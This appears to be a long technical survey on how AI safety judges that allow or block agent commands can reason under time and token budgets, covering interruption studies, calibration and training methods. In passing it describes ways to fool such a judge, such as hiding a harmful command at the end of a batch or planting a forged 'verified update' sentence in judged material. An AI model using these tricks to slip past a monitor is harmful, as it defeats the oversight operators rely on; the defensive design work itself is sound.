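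Telling a judge how much is at stake may not be enough to make it think harder about the cases that matter most. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with a stated point value for each problem and one token budget for the whole exam. The correlation between a problem's value and the effort spent on it was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three lengths. Effort was far more strongly related to position, with later problems getting less (correlations of −0.17, −0.38 and −0.48). Instructions to plan spread the effort more evenly but did not direct it to the valuable problems.

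These results suggest that the surrounding system should set the budget for each kind of action. They don't show that a judge would ignore stated costs when it sees one command at a time, since that task is easier than these exams. They are also a reason not to give a judge many commands in one prompt. The five open-weight models did no reasoning on about half the problems in the 20-problem exams, and an attacker could try to place a harmful command near the end of a batch.

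Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, are more optimistic. They find that reasoning models have information about when to stop, but that the usual way of sampling their text hides it. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' findings, because a model may detect that it has finished a problem without giving more effort to problems that matter more. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent with an explicit component for choosing what to work on. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, this agent did better in every matched comparison at the main budgets. It also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work.

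### Dividing a budget between tasks

*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) describes AVA, a controller that combines several of these ideas. It divides a fixed budget between exploring more solutions, sampling more answers and verifying the answers it has. To do this, it estimates how uncertain the current answer is and how much reliability each kind of work would add. The code repository, *Anytime Verified Agents (AVA)* (llmsresearch, 2026), includes code that estimates uncertainty from the model's token probabilities and from agreement between samples. It calibrates scores by isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls from raw scores to observed accuracy. The repository's sample experiments use budgets of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens, and its introductory example sets a target reliability of 0.9.

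Patel tested AVA with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. AVA reached the same reliability levels with less compute than fixed-depth search, majority voting over several answers, or verifying every answer, and with comparable accuracy. Unlike safety judging, none of these tasks makes one kind of error much worse than another. A 90% reliability target would be a poor stopping rule for the branch deletion, where a 10% chance of harm is five times the blocking threshold.

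Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, consider a judge that gives varying scores when asked about the same item repeatedly. They want to divide *B* queries among *K* items so that the largest error in any item's average score is as small as possible. If the variances σᵢ² are known, the best allocation is roughly proportional to them:

$$n_i \approx \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,B$$

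With 100 queries and two items whose variances are 4 and 1, the items get 80 and 20 queries, and both averages have a standard error of about 0.22. An equal split would give standard errors of 0.28 and 0.14. Since the variances are unknown in practice, the ROBIN-HOOD algorithm first queries every item equally often to estimate them. It then repeatedly picks the item with the highest ratio of estimated variance to queries so far, using a deliberately high estimate so that it doesn't neglect an item too early.

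Saha and colleagues tested ROBIN-HOOD on stored ratings of 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Two small models had each rated every pair 30 times on each of four attributes. For helpfulness as rated by GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error after 50,000 queries was 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD and 0.413 with equal allocation, which still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000 queries. Saha and colleagues conclude that their method roughly halves the number of queries needed, but this held in only four of the eight combinations of model and attribute. In the other four, ROBIN-HOOD's error at 50,000 queries was 6 to 22% higher than that of equal allocation at 100,000, though it was always lower at equal budgets. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several judges with different prices, so that a cheap specialised judge can handle the items on which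 it is reliable.

This method suits offline evaluation better than it suits a judge that has to rule while a command waits. The initial phase alone took 20,164 queries, about 20 per item. The value of another query also depends on more than variance. With a threshold of 0.02, if a command's scores range from 0.5 to 0.7, more queries would reduce the error in the average but could hardly change the verdict. Scores between 0.01 and 0.04 vary much less, but another query could change the verdict. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the variance is zero and the method soon stops querying that item.

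### The cost of deciding how long to think

The main objection to metareasoning is that estimating the value of more thinking also takes computation. A judge that uses 300 tokens to decide whether to think for another 300 may lose more than it could gain. Horvitz and colleagues recognised that this overhead could be significant and suggested doing the analysis offline where it would otherwise cancel the benefit.

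For Hansen and Zilberstein's policy, for example, with 100 levels of *p* and 20 possible stopping points, the dynamic program takes on the order of 200,000 operations and runs once, before deployment. After that, the system only has to look up whether to stop. Carlin and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, call the run-time overhead of this approach negligible, although forcing an answer to obtain *p* still uses tokens. Learned rules can avoid using those tokens. The estimator that Davidov and colleagues use reads the model's internal states and adds about 10,000 parameters to models with billions. Most of the added computation happens during preparation. Ehab and colleagues took between one and four days per model to generate and grade the partial traces on four A100 graphics processors.

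Simpler rules may also be good enough. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a result by Hammar and colleagues that, for models that repeatedly refine their own answers, the best stopping threshold does not depend on how many rounds remain. A designer could instead fix a time limit for each kind of action in advance. Hansen and Zilberstein consider this adequate when there is little uncertainty about how fast the answer will improve or how urgent it will become.

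To set such limits, the designer needs to know how much extra reasoning helps. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes measuring this by giving the same model the same item with randomly assigned budgets. Without random assignment, comparing long traces with short ones would be misleading, because harder items tend to produce longer traces.

The need for calibrated probabilities is harder to avoid. In the worked example, suppose that 3% of the commands the judge scores at 0.01 are actually harmful, while its other score, 0.55, is accurate. Allowing a low-scored command then has an expected loss of 1.5, and the overall expected loss after thinking is about 1.33, compared with 0.88 for blocking every command without further thought. Because of an error of two percentage points, thinking raises the expected loss by 0.44 instead of lowering it by 0.41.

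A designer can use labelled commands to correct the scores, as AVA's calibration does for its own tasks, or choose a stopping threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Both methods need a lot of data because the threshold is low. If 3 of 300 commands with a given score are harmful, the true rate could easily be above 2%. Finding 10 in 1,000 would be just about enough to place the rate below the threshold, and the designer would need similar numbers for each score at each checkpoint where the judge might stop. The rates would also hold only for commands like those in the sample, and an attacker would look for commands that the judge scores too low. Without such data, a cautious system can still use extra thinking to change an allow to a block, while leaving its early blocks in place.

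## The Berkeley tests of reasoning models stopped mid-thought

Checkpoint verdicts depend on a model stopping its reasoning when told to and answering from the reasoning it already has. Wu and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether models do this and found that they often don't. Their main results cover three models whose weights are public: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron-3-Nano, for a total of five model families. The tasks were mathematics problems, from school word problems (GSM8K) to a hard American competition (AIME), and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average to solve a programming problem, so a user might well want to interrupt it.

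### Two kinds of interruption

For each problem, the researchers first let the model finish and recorded its full reasoning trace. They then kept only the first 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the trace, inserted an interruption, and let the model carry on from there. They measured

$$A_i(X) = \Pr(a' = a^* \mid X, i), \qquad L_i(X) = |r'| + |a'|$$

where *X* is the fraction of the trace kept, *i* the text of the interruption, *r*′ any further reasoning, *a*′ the model's new answer and *a*\* the correct one. *A* is accuracy. *L* is the number of tokens the model writes after the cut, which largely determines how long the user still has to wait.

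The hard interrupt came in two forms. The milder one inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and let the model answer in any format. The stricter one also inserted the opening of the answer in a set format, such as a box for a mathematical result, for the model to complete. The soft interrupt inserted a remark, in the model's own voice, that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible, but the model could then continue reasoning.

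Under hard interrupts, later cuts mostly gave higher accuracy, so the models behaved roughly like anytime algorithms. The exceptions were Magistral on AIME at the 30% cut, and programming, where a late cut gave slightly better results than no cut. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, cutting in the middle of a paragraph instead of at the end made no real difference.

The effect of interruption depended on how hard the problem was. The researchers sorted the AIME problems by the length of the full trace. Interruption barely affected the three main models on the problems with the shortest traces, and accuracy on those with the longest was low with or without it. The drop in accuracy came on the problems in between, which a model can solve if it has enough time. The branch deletion is probably this kind of problem for a safety judge.

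### Reasoning that moves into the answer

On their project page, Wu and colleagues report that accuracy fell little even when they removed half of the reasoning, as long as the model could write its answer freely. Accuracy on mathematics fell sharply when they forced the answer format. The results differed because models that could write freely continued reasoning inside the answer, which the researchers call reasoning leakage. After early cuts on the harder tasks, answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual. Forcing the format had little effect in programming because the models continued to reason in code comments. In one published example, the model stops partway through a program about road networks and writes dozens of comment lines proposing conditions, testing them on sample data and rejecting them.

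A token limit on reasoning therefore does not limit response time. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that end a reasoning trace once the model seems to have settled on an answer, and shows that longer answers can cancel much of the saving. For R1-Distill-14B, one method shortened the average trace from 4,156 tokens to 3,262, but the average answer grew from 547 tokens to 1,252, so the total fell by only 4%.

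Placing an answer template directly after the end marker cut the average answer to 136 tokens and the total to 28% below the full run's. Accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 73.3% without the template. Models that are still reasoning after the cut often write a second end marker when they finish. When Koh and colleagues tried the cruder fix of blocking this second marker, answers grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%.

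The template did not reduce accuracy here, although forcing the format did in the Berkeley tests, probably because the two studies stopped the models at different points. Koh and colleagues stopped where the model already seemed confident, while Wu and colleagues stopped at fixed fractions of the trace. A deadline, like a fixed fraction, falls at an arbitrary point in the reasoning, so the designer of a judge should expect some loss of accuracy.

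A safety verdict is much easier to constrain than a computer program. After the cut, the system can insert the opening of the verdict and permit only two continuations, "allow" and "block", which leaves no room for reasoning to leak into the answer. The verdict should come before any explanation, because a judge asked for a reason first can continue its reasoning there, as the programming models did in their comments. The designer also has to measure the judge's accuracy under this constraint, since tests with free-form answers would include the benefit of leaked reasoning.

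The constraint also determines which answer counts. The smallest model in the Berkeley tests, Qwen3-1.7B, had to give a person's age in a word problem. It put 12 in the box, then worked through the steps and put the correct answer, 24, in a second box. Software that reads the first box on time gets the wrong answer, because the correct one comes late. The judges that Villuri and colleagues tested sometimes contradicted themselves in the same way.

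*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) uses a constrained format of this kind for general decisions. It cuts the reasoning at a set number of tokens, appends the opening of an answer and reads the probability of each option. With Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning of up to 256 tokens did not significantly improve accuracy because the model used those tokens to restate the task. Accuracy rose steadily only beyond 512 tokens. The half-finished trace in the branch example is also mostly restatement (the command deletes branches, and the user asked for a clean-up). A verdict forced at that point would be readable, but it might be no better than one without reasoning.

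If the reasoning and the answer share a token limit, the reasoning can use up all of it, as in the ten-token *SLMJury* test. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that models did better without reasoning than with it at every shared limit it compared. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), several judges vote on whether a mathematical solution is sound, and a judge that uses its whole limit on reasoning casts no vote. A solution can then lose its majority without any judge rejecting it. To avoid this, a system must stop the reasoning while tokens remain for the verdict.

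### Asking the model to hurry

A soft interrupt asks the model to wrap up but lets it choose how. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS usually wrote less after the request, while Magistral hardly changed. Accuracy held up on the easier tasks but dropped by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Wu and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the loss to what they call panic, which they define as the model ending its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context.

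GPT-OSS-20B panicked on 27% of AIME attempts when the request came a tenth of the way through the trace, on about 30% when it came three tenths of the way through, and on 5% when it came near the end. On programming problems, the rate stayed between 5% and 8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often, in 52.8% of cases compared with 30.7% for the 20B version.

In one published example, a lottery player needs at least two matching numbers to win a prize. GPT-OSS had already counted the 115 winning draws that the correct answer depends on when it was asked to hurry. It stopped reasoning at once and repeated the 115 in its answer, but then wrote the final probability as 1/105 instead of 1/115.

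For a judge with a deadline, a soft warning may be worse than a hard stop. Suppose the judge has ten seconds. A warning has to come early enough for the judge to act on it, say after three seconds, and if the judge then abandons its reasoning and answers at once, its verdict rests on only three seconds of reasoning. A hard stop after nine seconds, followed by a one-word verdict, allows nine seconds of reasoning. A system that uses warnings still needs a hard stop, because a model like Magistral may not speed up. Warnings near the end of a trace sometimes made the output longer, since the models spent tokens discussing the request. Wu and colleagues did not compare the two interrupts under equal deadlines, so this is an inference from their results. A system with warnings could also save the trace before the warning and resume from it if the judge answers after only a few tokens.

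Prompting for shorter reasoning did not remove these faults. The researchers tried Chain of Draft, which has the model reason in terse notes, with Qwen3-8B. After a hard interrupt at the 30% point, answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench. When the researchers asked the model to hurry at the same point on AIME, the panic rate was 13.1%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary reasoning. Perhaps terse notes give the model less to base an answer on. Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions instead, and AnytimeReasoner already trains a model to answer from unfinished reasoning.

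### When the request changes

The user may also add "only the local ones" while the judge is still reasoning. Wu and colleagues studied such changes by altering problems and inserting the correction partway through the trace. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. When it came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors were due to what they call self-doubt, where the model treats the correction as possibly not genuine and continues with the original problem. A judge that did this could approve the deletion after the user had ruled it out.

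Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, solved the problem on the easier mathematics tasks and reduced it on the harder ones. A safety judge would need to protect such a sentence, because an attacker who placed a similar one in the material under judgment might get a forged permission accepted. Restarting the judge with the corrected request avoids the conflict between old and new instructions, and is probably worth the extra time for an irreversible command. In the Berkeley tests, however, continuing with the added sentence usually took less computation than starting over, and some models handle late changes well. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites and found that Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the user's change came late, while smaller models did best when it came early.

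### From mathematics to safety verdicts

Wu and colleagues did not test a safety judge, and no later study appears to have interrupted one at arbitrary points in its reasoning. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing ten methods for ending reasoning early. One of its eight benchmarks, HaluEval, requires models to judge, yes or no, whether a text contains made-up information. Once a model had given a correct answer on HaluEval, answers drawn from later in the same trace were wrong 3 to 21% of the time, depending on the model.

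Partial reasoning was also sometimes less accurate than no reasoning. On HaluEval and a second factuality benchmark combined, Qwen3.5-4B was right 52.4% of the time without reasoning and 56.9% with full reasoning, but only about 46% with two of the early-stopping methods. GPT-OSS-20B kept most of the gain from reasoning with the same two methods. A designer should therefore measure a judge's accuracy with no reasoning as well as at each stopping point. If accuracy is lower at the early stopping points, the system can keep the no-reasoning verdict until the reasoning has gone far enough to improve on it.

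Leakage also varied between models. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers for end markers and words such as "wait" and "hmm", and found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of the early stops for Qwen3.5-4B and almost none for GPT-OSS-20B. They also had another model grade how well the traces justified correct answers, and it gave the shortened traces lower marks in 63 of 64 comparisons. This matters if a judge's operator plans to show users the trace as the reason for a block.

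Interruptions may do less harm in ordinary content moderation. In Na's study of text moderation, a simple probe could read the verdict from a guard model's internal state near the start of the reasoning trace. A second study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), found that the length of a guard's reasoning had almost no relation to whether its verdict was right. Such a guard would probably give the same verdict if the system cut it off early. But neither study interrupted the reasoning, and both used short labelling tasks. *RealGuard* (2026) varied a safety classifier's reasoning from one to six hidden steps, but either the designers fixed the number beforehand or the classifier decided when to stop.

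Another limitation of the Berkeley tests is that they cut each trace at a fraction of its full length, which nobody knows until the model has finished. A live system has to set its limit in tokens or seconds, so the longest traces lose the largest share of their reasoning. With a 600-token limit, a judge completes a 500-token trace, but only 30% of a 2,000-token trace and 7.5% of an 8,000-token one. Wu and colleagues did regroup their AIME results by absolute length and saw the same general pattern.

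In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) applied fixed token limits to seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 65.5% with a limit of 500 tokens, 71.7% with 1,500 and 76.9% with no limit. The 1,500-token limit lowered accuracy by one percentage point on the medical questions of MedQA but by 15 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Likewise, a limit that looks harmless on average could reduce a judge's accuracy most on the commands that need the most thought.

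Wu and colleagues could not run their tests on closed models, because the providers don't let customers edit a reasoning trace while the model is writing it. Instead, they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thoughts in its ordinary output. All three faults appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave with its internal reasoning on. Operators who build a judge on a closed model face the same restriction. They can cancel a request that takes too long, but they can't force a verdict from the hidden trace.

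If the reasoning trace is visible, a second model can give the verdict instead. Wang and colleagues passed about the last 1,000 tokens of each unfinished trace to Jev, a model that scores a fixed list of options without writing any text, so it cannot continue the reasoning. With the 1,500-token limit, this raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, at slightly lower cost than asking the original model to answer. Part of the gain came from Jev's own ability, since it answered 68% of the questions correctly without seeing any reasoning.

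## AnytimeReasoner: training a model to answer from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models are trained largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores each final answer, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose one attempt at a math problem reaches the correct answer after 2,000 tokens and uses another 5,000 to check it, while a second finds the answer only in its last few lines. Both score 1, so training reinforces them equally. An attempt that runs past the token limit usually scores 0, whatever it had worked out by then. The model is therefore never trained to answer from unfinished reasoning, and its accuracy can improve when it finishes reasoning without improving when it is stopped at 3,000 tokens.

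### A reward at every cut

AnytimeReasoner, the training method of Qi and colleagues, rewards answers from unfinished traces as well. In principle it draws a thinking budget at random, cuts the trace there and scores the answer. Because a short answer takes few tokens compared with the trace, it can score several budgets at once and average over them:

1. The model writes a reasoning trace, up to the largest budget.
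2. The training program cuts copies of the trace at set lengths.
3. It adds an ellipsis, the marker that ends the thinking and the words "Final Answer" to each cut copy, and the model writes a short answer.
4. A checker gives each answer 1 or 0.
5. The program averages these rewards, weighting each by the probability of its budget.

The objective is

$$J_{\text{anytime}}(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_j\,r_\phi(x,z_{\le b_j})\right]$$

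where *x* is a problem, *z* the trace that a model with parameters θ writes for it, *b*₁ to *b*ₘ the budgets and *P*ⱼ the probability of budget *b*ⱼ. The truncated trace *z*≤*b*ⱼ is the first *b*ⱼ tokens of *z*, or all of *z* if it ended sooner. The reward *r*_φ is the expected score of the answer that a model with parameters φ writes from that much reasoning. Ordinary training is the special case in which *P*ₘ is 1.

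If the token budget is equally likely to be 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000, an attempt that reaches the right answer by token 2,000 and keeps it scores 1, and one that reaches it only after token 6,000 scores 0.25. An attempt that has the right answer at the first two budgets but then changes to a wrong one scores 0.5, whereas ordinary training would give it 0.

The objective has separate parameters for thinking and answering because they are different skills, although one model usually does both. AnytimeReasoner trains the thinking on whatever budget probabilities the developer chooses, but it always trains the answering on all budgets equally, so the model practises answering from short traces even if the developer cares mostly about long ones.

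### Which tokens get the credit

Rewards at several cuts also show roughly where in the trace the answer became right. The method credits each token with the sum of the weighted rewards at the cuts after it. If an answer is wrong at 2,000 tokens and right at the other three cuts, the tokens between 2,000 and 4,000 get 0.75, and those between 4,000 and 6,000 get 0.5.

These raw figures are noisy, since any attempt at an easy problem collects high rewards. Training therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect. GRPO, the standard method that Qi and colleagues compare against, uses the average over a group of attempts at the same problem. Their own method, Budget Relative Policy Optimization, also uses how well the same trace did at the cuts it has already passed. If *j* is the next cut, the baseline is

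$$V=\frac{j-1}{m}V_1+\frac{m-j+1}{m}V_2$$

where *V*₂ is the group's average reward from cut *j* on. *V*₁ is the trace's own average score at earlier cuts, with recent cuts counting more, multiplied by the total probability of the cuts that remain. The trace's own record counts for more as the trace gets longer.

Suppose the group averages 0.30 from the second cut on and 0.20 from the third, and each cut counts half as much as the next. In the example, the tokens between 2,000 and 4,000 then get a credit of about 0.53, and the next 2,000 get 0.23. With the group average alone, they would get 0.45 and 0.30. So the new baseline moves credit towards the reasoning that fixed the answer.

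### What it gained on mathematics

Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 40,315 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight traces and then four answers of at most 128 tokens at each of the four budgets above. Training took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs, less than 10% longer than training with GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

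| Training | Average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 45.6 |
| GRPO | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| AnytimeReasoner, thinking rewarded only at 8,000 | 44.9 | 52.7 |
| AnytimeReasoner, longer budgets weighted more | 45.6 | 52.6 |
| AnytimeReasoner, all budgets equal | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The version with equal weights did best at small budgets, and the three versions converged at large ones. It beat GRPO by 3.0 points on average, but the version that rewarded thinking only at 8,000 tokens already beat GRPO by 1.9 points. Those 1.9 points came from the practice in answering and the better baseline. In a separate test, Qi and colleagues kept GRPO's training for the thinking and changed only the training for the answering, which they applied at all four cuts. This also clearly raised accuracy, so anyone adapting the method to a judge might start with this change.

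On a 7-billion-parameter model, AnytimeReasoner's accuracy averaged across budgets was up to about 5 points higher than GRPO's. At the full budget, AnytimeReasoner was ahead for most of the training, but the results varied a lot.

### Whether early rewards help the final answer

Qi and colleagues argue that training for early answers should also improve final ones. If more thinking never hurts on average, the anytime objective can't exceed the ordinary one, *J*. They prove that

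$$J_{\text{anytime}}\le J\le \frac{J_{\text{anytime}}}{P_m}$$

so pushing up the anytime objective pushes up a lower bound on final accuracy. But the bound is loose. With four equal budgets, an anytime score of 0.46 is compatible with any final accuracy from 0.46 to 1. Training could raise the anytime score to 0.50 and lower final accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60 without violating the inequality.

The argument about credit is better, but the evidence for it is mixed. Adding rewards at the cuts to plain GRPO improved final accuracy during training and shortened the traces. But in the table, where all three versions have the better baseline and the practice in answering, early rewards barely changed final accuracy (52.5% or 52.6%, compared with 52.7%). It is still useful that early rewards seem to do almost no harm to final accuracy on these problems, though this is a weaker claim than that they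 improve it.

None of these tests gave the model more tokens than its largest training budget, so they may have missed a loss of accuracy at larger budgets. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B using GRPO with a limit of 8,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, its accuracy at 8,000 tokens rose from 9.2% to 50.4%, but at 64,000 tokens it fell from 78.8% to 56.5%. The model had learned to write short traces and no longer used the extra tokens.

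When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced an answer from each trace that hit the limit during training and rewarded it if correct, the loss at 64,000 tokens almost vanished, but so did the gain at 8,000. But they did not force answers during testing, so their results may understate what that model could do if interrupted. They leave training across several budgets to future work. Until someone tests it, training should include the longest budget that the judge will ever get.

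### Whether the model can pick out its best answer

The premise that more thinking never hurts on average depends on how well the model extracts an answer from its trace. A longer trace contains everything in the shorter one, so a model that extracted answers perfectly could ignore the later part and do no worse. Qi and colleagues assume perfect extraction in their proof and use the same idea to justify their baseline. If extraction is imperfect, more thinking could hurt on average, but the baseline is still valid because a poor estimate makes training noisier without pushing it towards wrong answers.

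The assumption is at least plausible in mathematics, because checking a candidate answer is often much easier than finding it. Qi and colleagues say that their framework exploits this gap. A safety judge has no such check on its verdicts. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that learns when to reason. By the end of training, reasoning changed about 23% of one small model's verdicts from wrong to right and about 18% from right to wrong. Reasoning helped on balance, but a perfect reader would have kept the correct verdicts that it overturned.

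*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (Rahman, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tries to discourage such reversals by adding a bonus when further reasoning corrects a wrong answer and a penalty when it makes a right answer wrong. But over a whole trace these terms cancel, leaving only a bonus for being right at the last cut. For example, if the answers at three cuts are right, wrong and right, the bonuses and penalties are +1, −1 and +1, which is the same total as for three right answers. The paper's averaged reward is therefore equivalent to giving the largest budget more weight, which AnytimeReasoner can already do.

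### One number for the whole curve

A developer who compares several judges may want a single figure for accuracy at all budgets. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, propose the Anytime Index:

$$I=\frac{1}{M_{\max}\,(b_n-b_1)}\;\sum_{k=2}^{n}(b_k-b_{k-1})\cdot\frac{M_{k-1}+M_k}{2}$$

Here *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the budgets, *M*ₖ is the best score at any budget up to *b*ₖ, and *M*ₘₐₓ is the best score any compared method can reach. The sum is the area under the curve of best scores so far, and the fraction in front scales it to between 0 and 1.

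Suppose two judges are interrupted at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. Judge A is right on 60, 80, 70 and 70% of commands, and judge B on 60, 70, 75 and 80%. A's best scores so far are 60, 80, 80 and 80, so the area under its curve is 500 × (70 + 80 + 80) = 115,000. Dividing by 1,500 × 80 gives A an index of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for B. But at 2,000 tokens, A is right on 70% of commands and B on 80%. If the index used A's actual scores instead of its best scores, A would also get 0.90.

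The index is therefore fair to A only if the system can identify A's peak at 1,000 tokens and keeps the verdict from that point. Such declines occurred in the experiments. GPT-4o's trip plans got slightly worse at the largest budgets, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to the model revising plans that were already valid. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-oss-120B averaged 51.5% over all budgets but scored only 44.3% at the largest, yet its index was 63.8 out of 100. A developer should report the plain average and the score at each budget alongside the index.

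Zhang and colleagues also improve early answers without training the model. They sample 32 or 64 traces for each of a few example problems, cut them at each budget and score the resulting answers. For each budget, they put the most contrasting pair of traces into the prompt, one labelled good and the other poor. Averaged over trip planning, mathematics and science, this raised the index of all seven models tested by 1.1 to 11.1 points. For GPT-oss-120B on the science questions, the index rose by only 2.4 points but average accuracy rose by 14.7, because the examples removed most of the decline that the index had not shown.

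This approach would suit an operator who builds a judge on a closed model and has it reason in its ordinary output. However, the model has to process the examples with every request, and in trip planning the eight pairs contain up to 7,200 tokens of reasoning.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward pays a judge for guessing

To train a judge the way AnytimeReasoner trains its model, a developer would first need labelled verdicts. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, but whether to allow the branch deletion depends on what the user asked for, so somebody has to label the command together with the conversation. The labelled set should also include pairs that differ only in a decisive detail, such as the same deletion with and without an earlier message that covers the remote branches. If most verdicts are obvious from the first line, training at early cuts teaches the judge little.

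Replacing right and wrong answers with right and wrong verdicts would cause a further problem, because verdicts are easier to guess. A random guess at an open-ended mathematics problem is almost never right, so a reward at 2,000 tokens is good evidence of progress. If half the commands are harmful, a random yes/no verdict is right half the time, so a trace that has established nothing still earns credit at about half of its cuts. If only 10% are harmful, a judge that always answers "allow" collects 90% of the possible reward at every cut.

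A right-or-wrong reward also doesn't train the judge to report its uncertainty. If the probability of harm is *p*, the judge maximizes its expected reward by giving the more likely verdict. That expected reward is max(*p*, 1 − *p*), whether the judge states 51% confidence or 99%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that such rewards encourage overconfident guessing, since abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer.

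They add a second term, so that the reward becomes

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. The squared difference is the Brier score. An answer with probability *p* of being correct earns most when *q* = *p*, and its expected reward is then *p*². The model therefore does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating its true confidence. On questions that require combining several facts, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward. All these answers came at the end of complete traces.

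### A reward for honest probabilities at each cut

A judge's task allows a simpler design, in which the judge states only a probability of harm and the surrounding system turns it into a verdict. Write *h* = 1 for a harmful command and *h* = 0 for a harmless one, and *q*ⱼ for the judge's probability at cut *j*. The training objective could then be

$$J_{\text{judge}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_j\,S(q_j,h)\right],\qquad S(q,h)=-(q-h)^2$$

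If a share *p* of the commands that look alike at this cut are harmful, the expected score is −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *q* = *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If half the commands are harmful and the judge can't yet tell which, its best answer is 0.5. That answer scores −0.25 whatever the label, so the judge no longer gets credit for lucky guesses.

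However, the Brier score penalizes errors too lightly near the blocking threshold, where a safety judge needs precision. With the earlier costs of 50 for a missed harm and 1 for a needless block, that threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. Suppose 4% of the commands in some group are harmful and the judge estimates 1%. The system then allows all the commands in the group when it should block them, yet the average score falls by only 0.0009.

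Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, use a family of proper scoring rules that can fix this. In the notation used here, it is

$$S_w(q,h)=\int_0^q (h-c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

where *w*(*c*) sets how much errors matter around probability *c*. A uniform weight gives half the Brier score, up to a constant that doesn't depend on *q*. If we put all the weight at 1/51 instead, the judge gains 50/51 for blocking a harmful command, loses 1/51 for blocking a harmless one and gets nothing for allowing either. Those are the original costs, 50 to 1, on a smaller scale. Saying 1% when the truth is 4% now costs 0.020, compared with 0.00045 under the uniform weight. A mixture of the two would charge for costly errors and still reward honest probabilities everywhere else. Zhuang and colleagues also use a mixture, but they put the extra weight on high probabilities, the wrong end for this judge.

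Their models make many kinds of multiple-choice decisions, and the training set includes some safety data. The reward is how much the reasoning improves the model's score, minus a penalty for traces beyond a set length. A frozen copy of the model computes the probabilities before and after the reasoning, so the model can earn a higher reward only by writing more useful reasoning. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of traces that finished within 4,096 tokens rose from 45.9% to 93.9%, with accuracy on held-out questions almost unchanged. For the 4-billion-parameter model, starting the penalty at 512 tokens instead of 3,072 cut accuracy on a benchmark of contrasting pairs from 59.9% to 52.9%. A judge trained with too much weight on early cutoffs might similarly lose accuracy on hard commands.

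Only the reasoning needs reinforcement learning. Once the reasoning trace is fixed and the label is known, a developer can train the stated probability directly on the scoring rule. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends reinforcement learning when the developer sees only the outcome of the action taken, but here the label is known.

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trains probabilities directly in this way at every possible stopping point. The model reasons by passing its internal state through the same layers up to eight times, without writing its reasoning out, and a readout after each pass gives a probability for every option. Training at every pass gave 58.4% accuracy after the first pass, compared with 35.6% when only the last pass was trained. Accuracy rose to 72.0% after eight passes, but calibration improved only up to the third. After that, confidence kept rising although most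 answers had settled. So even a judge trained with a proper scoring rule at each cut still needs its calibration checked at each cut on new commands.

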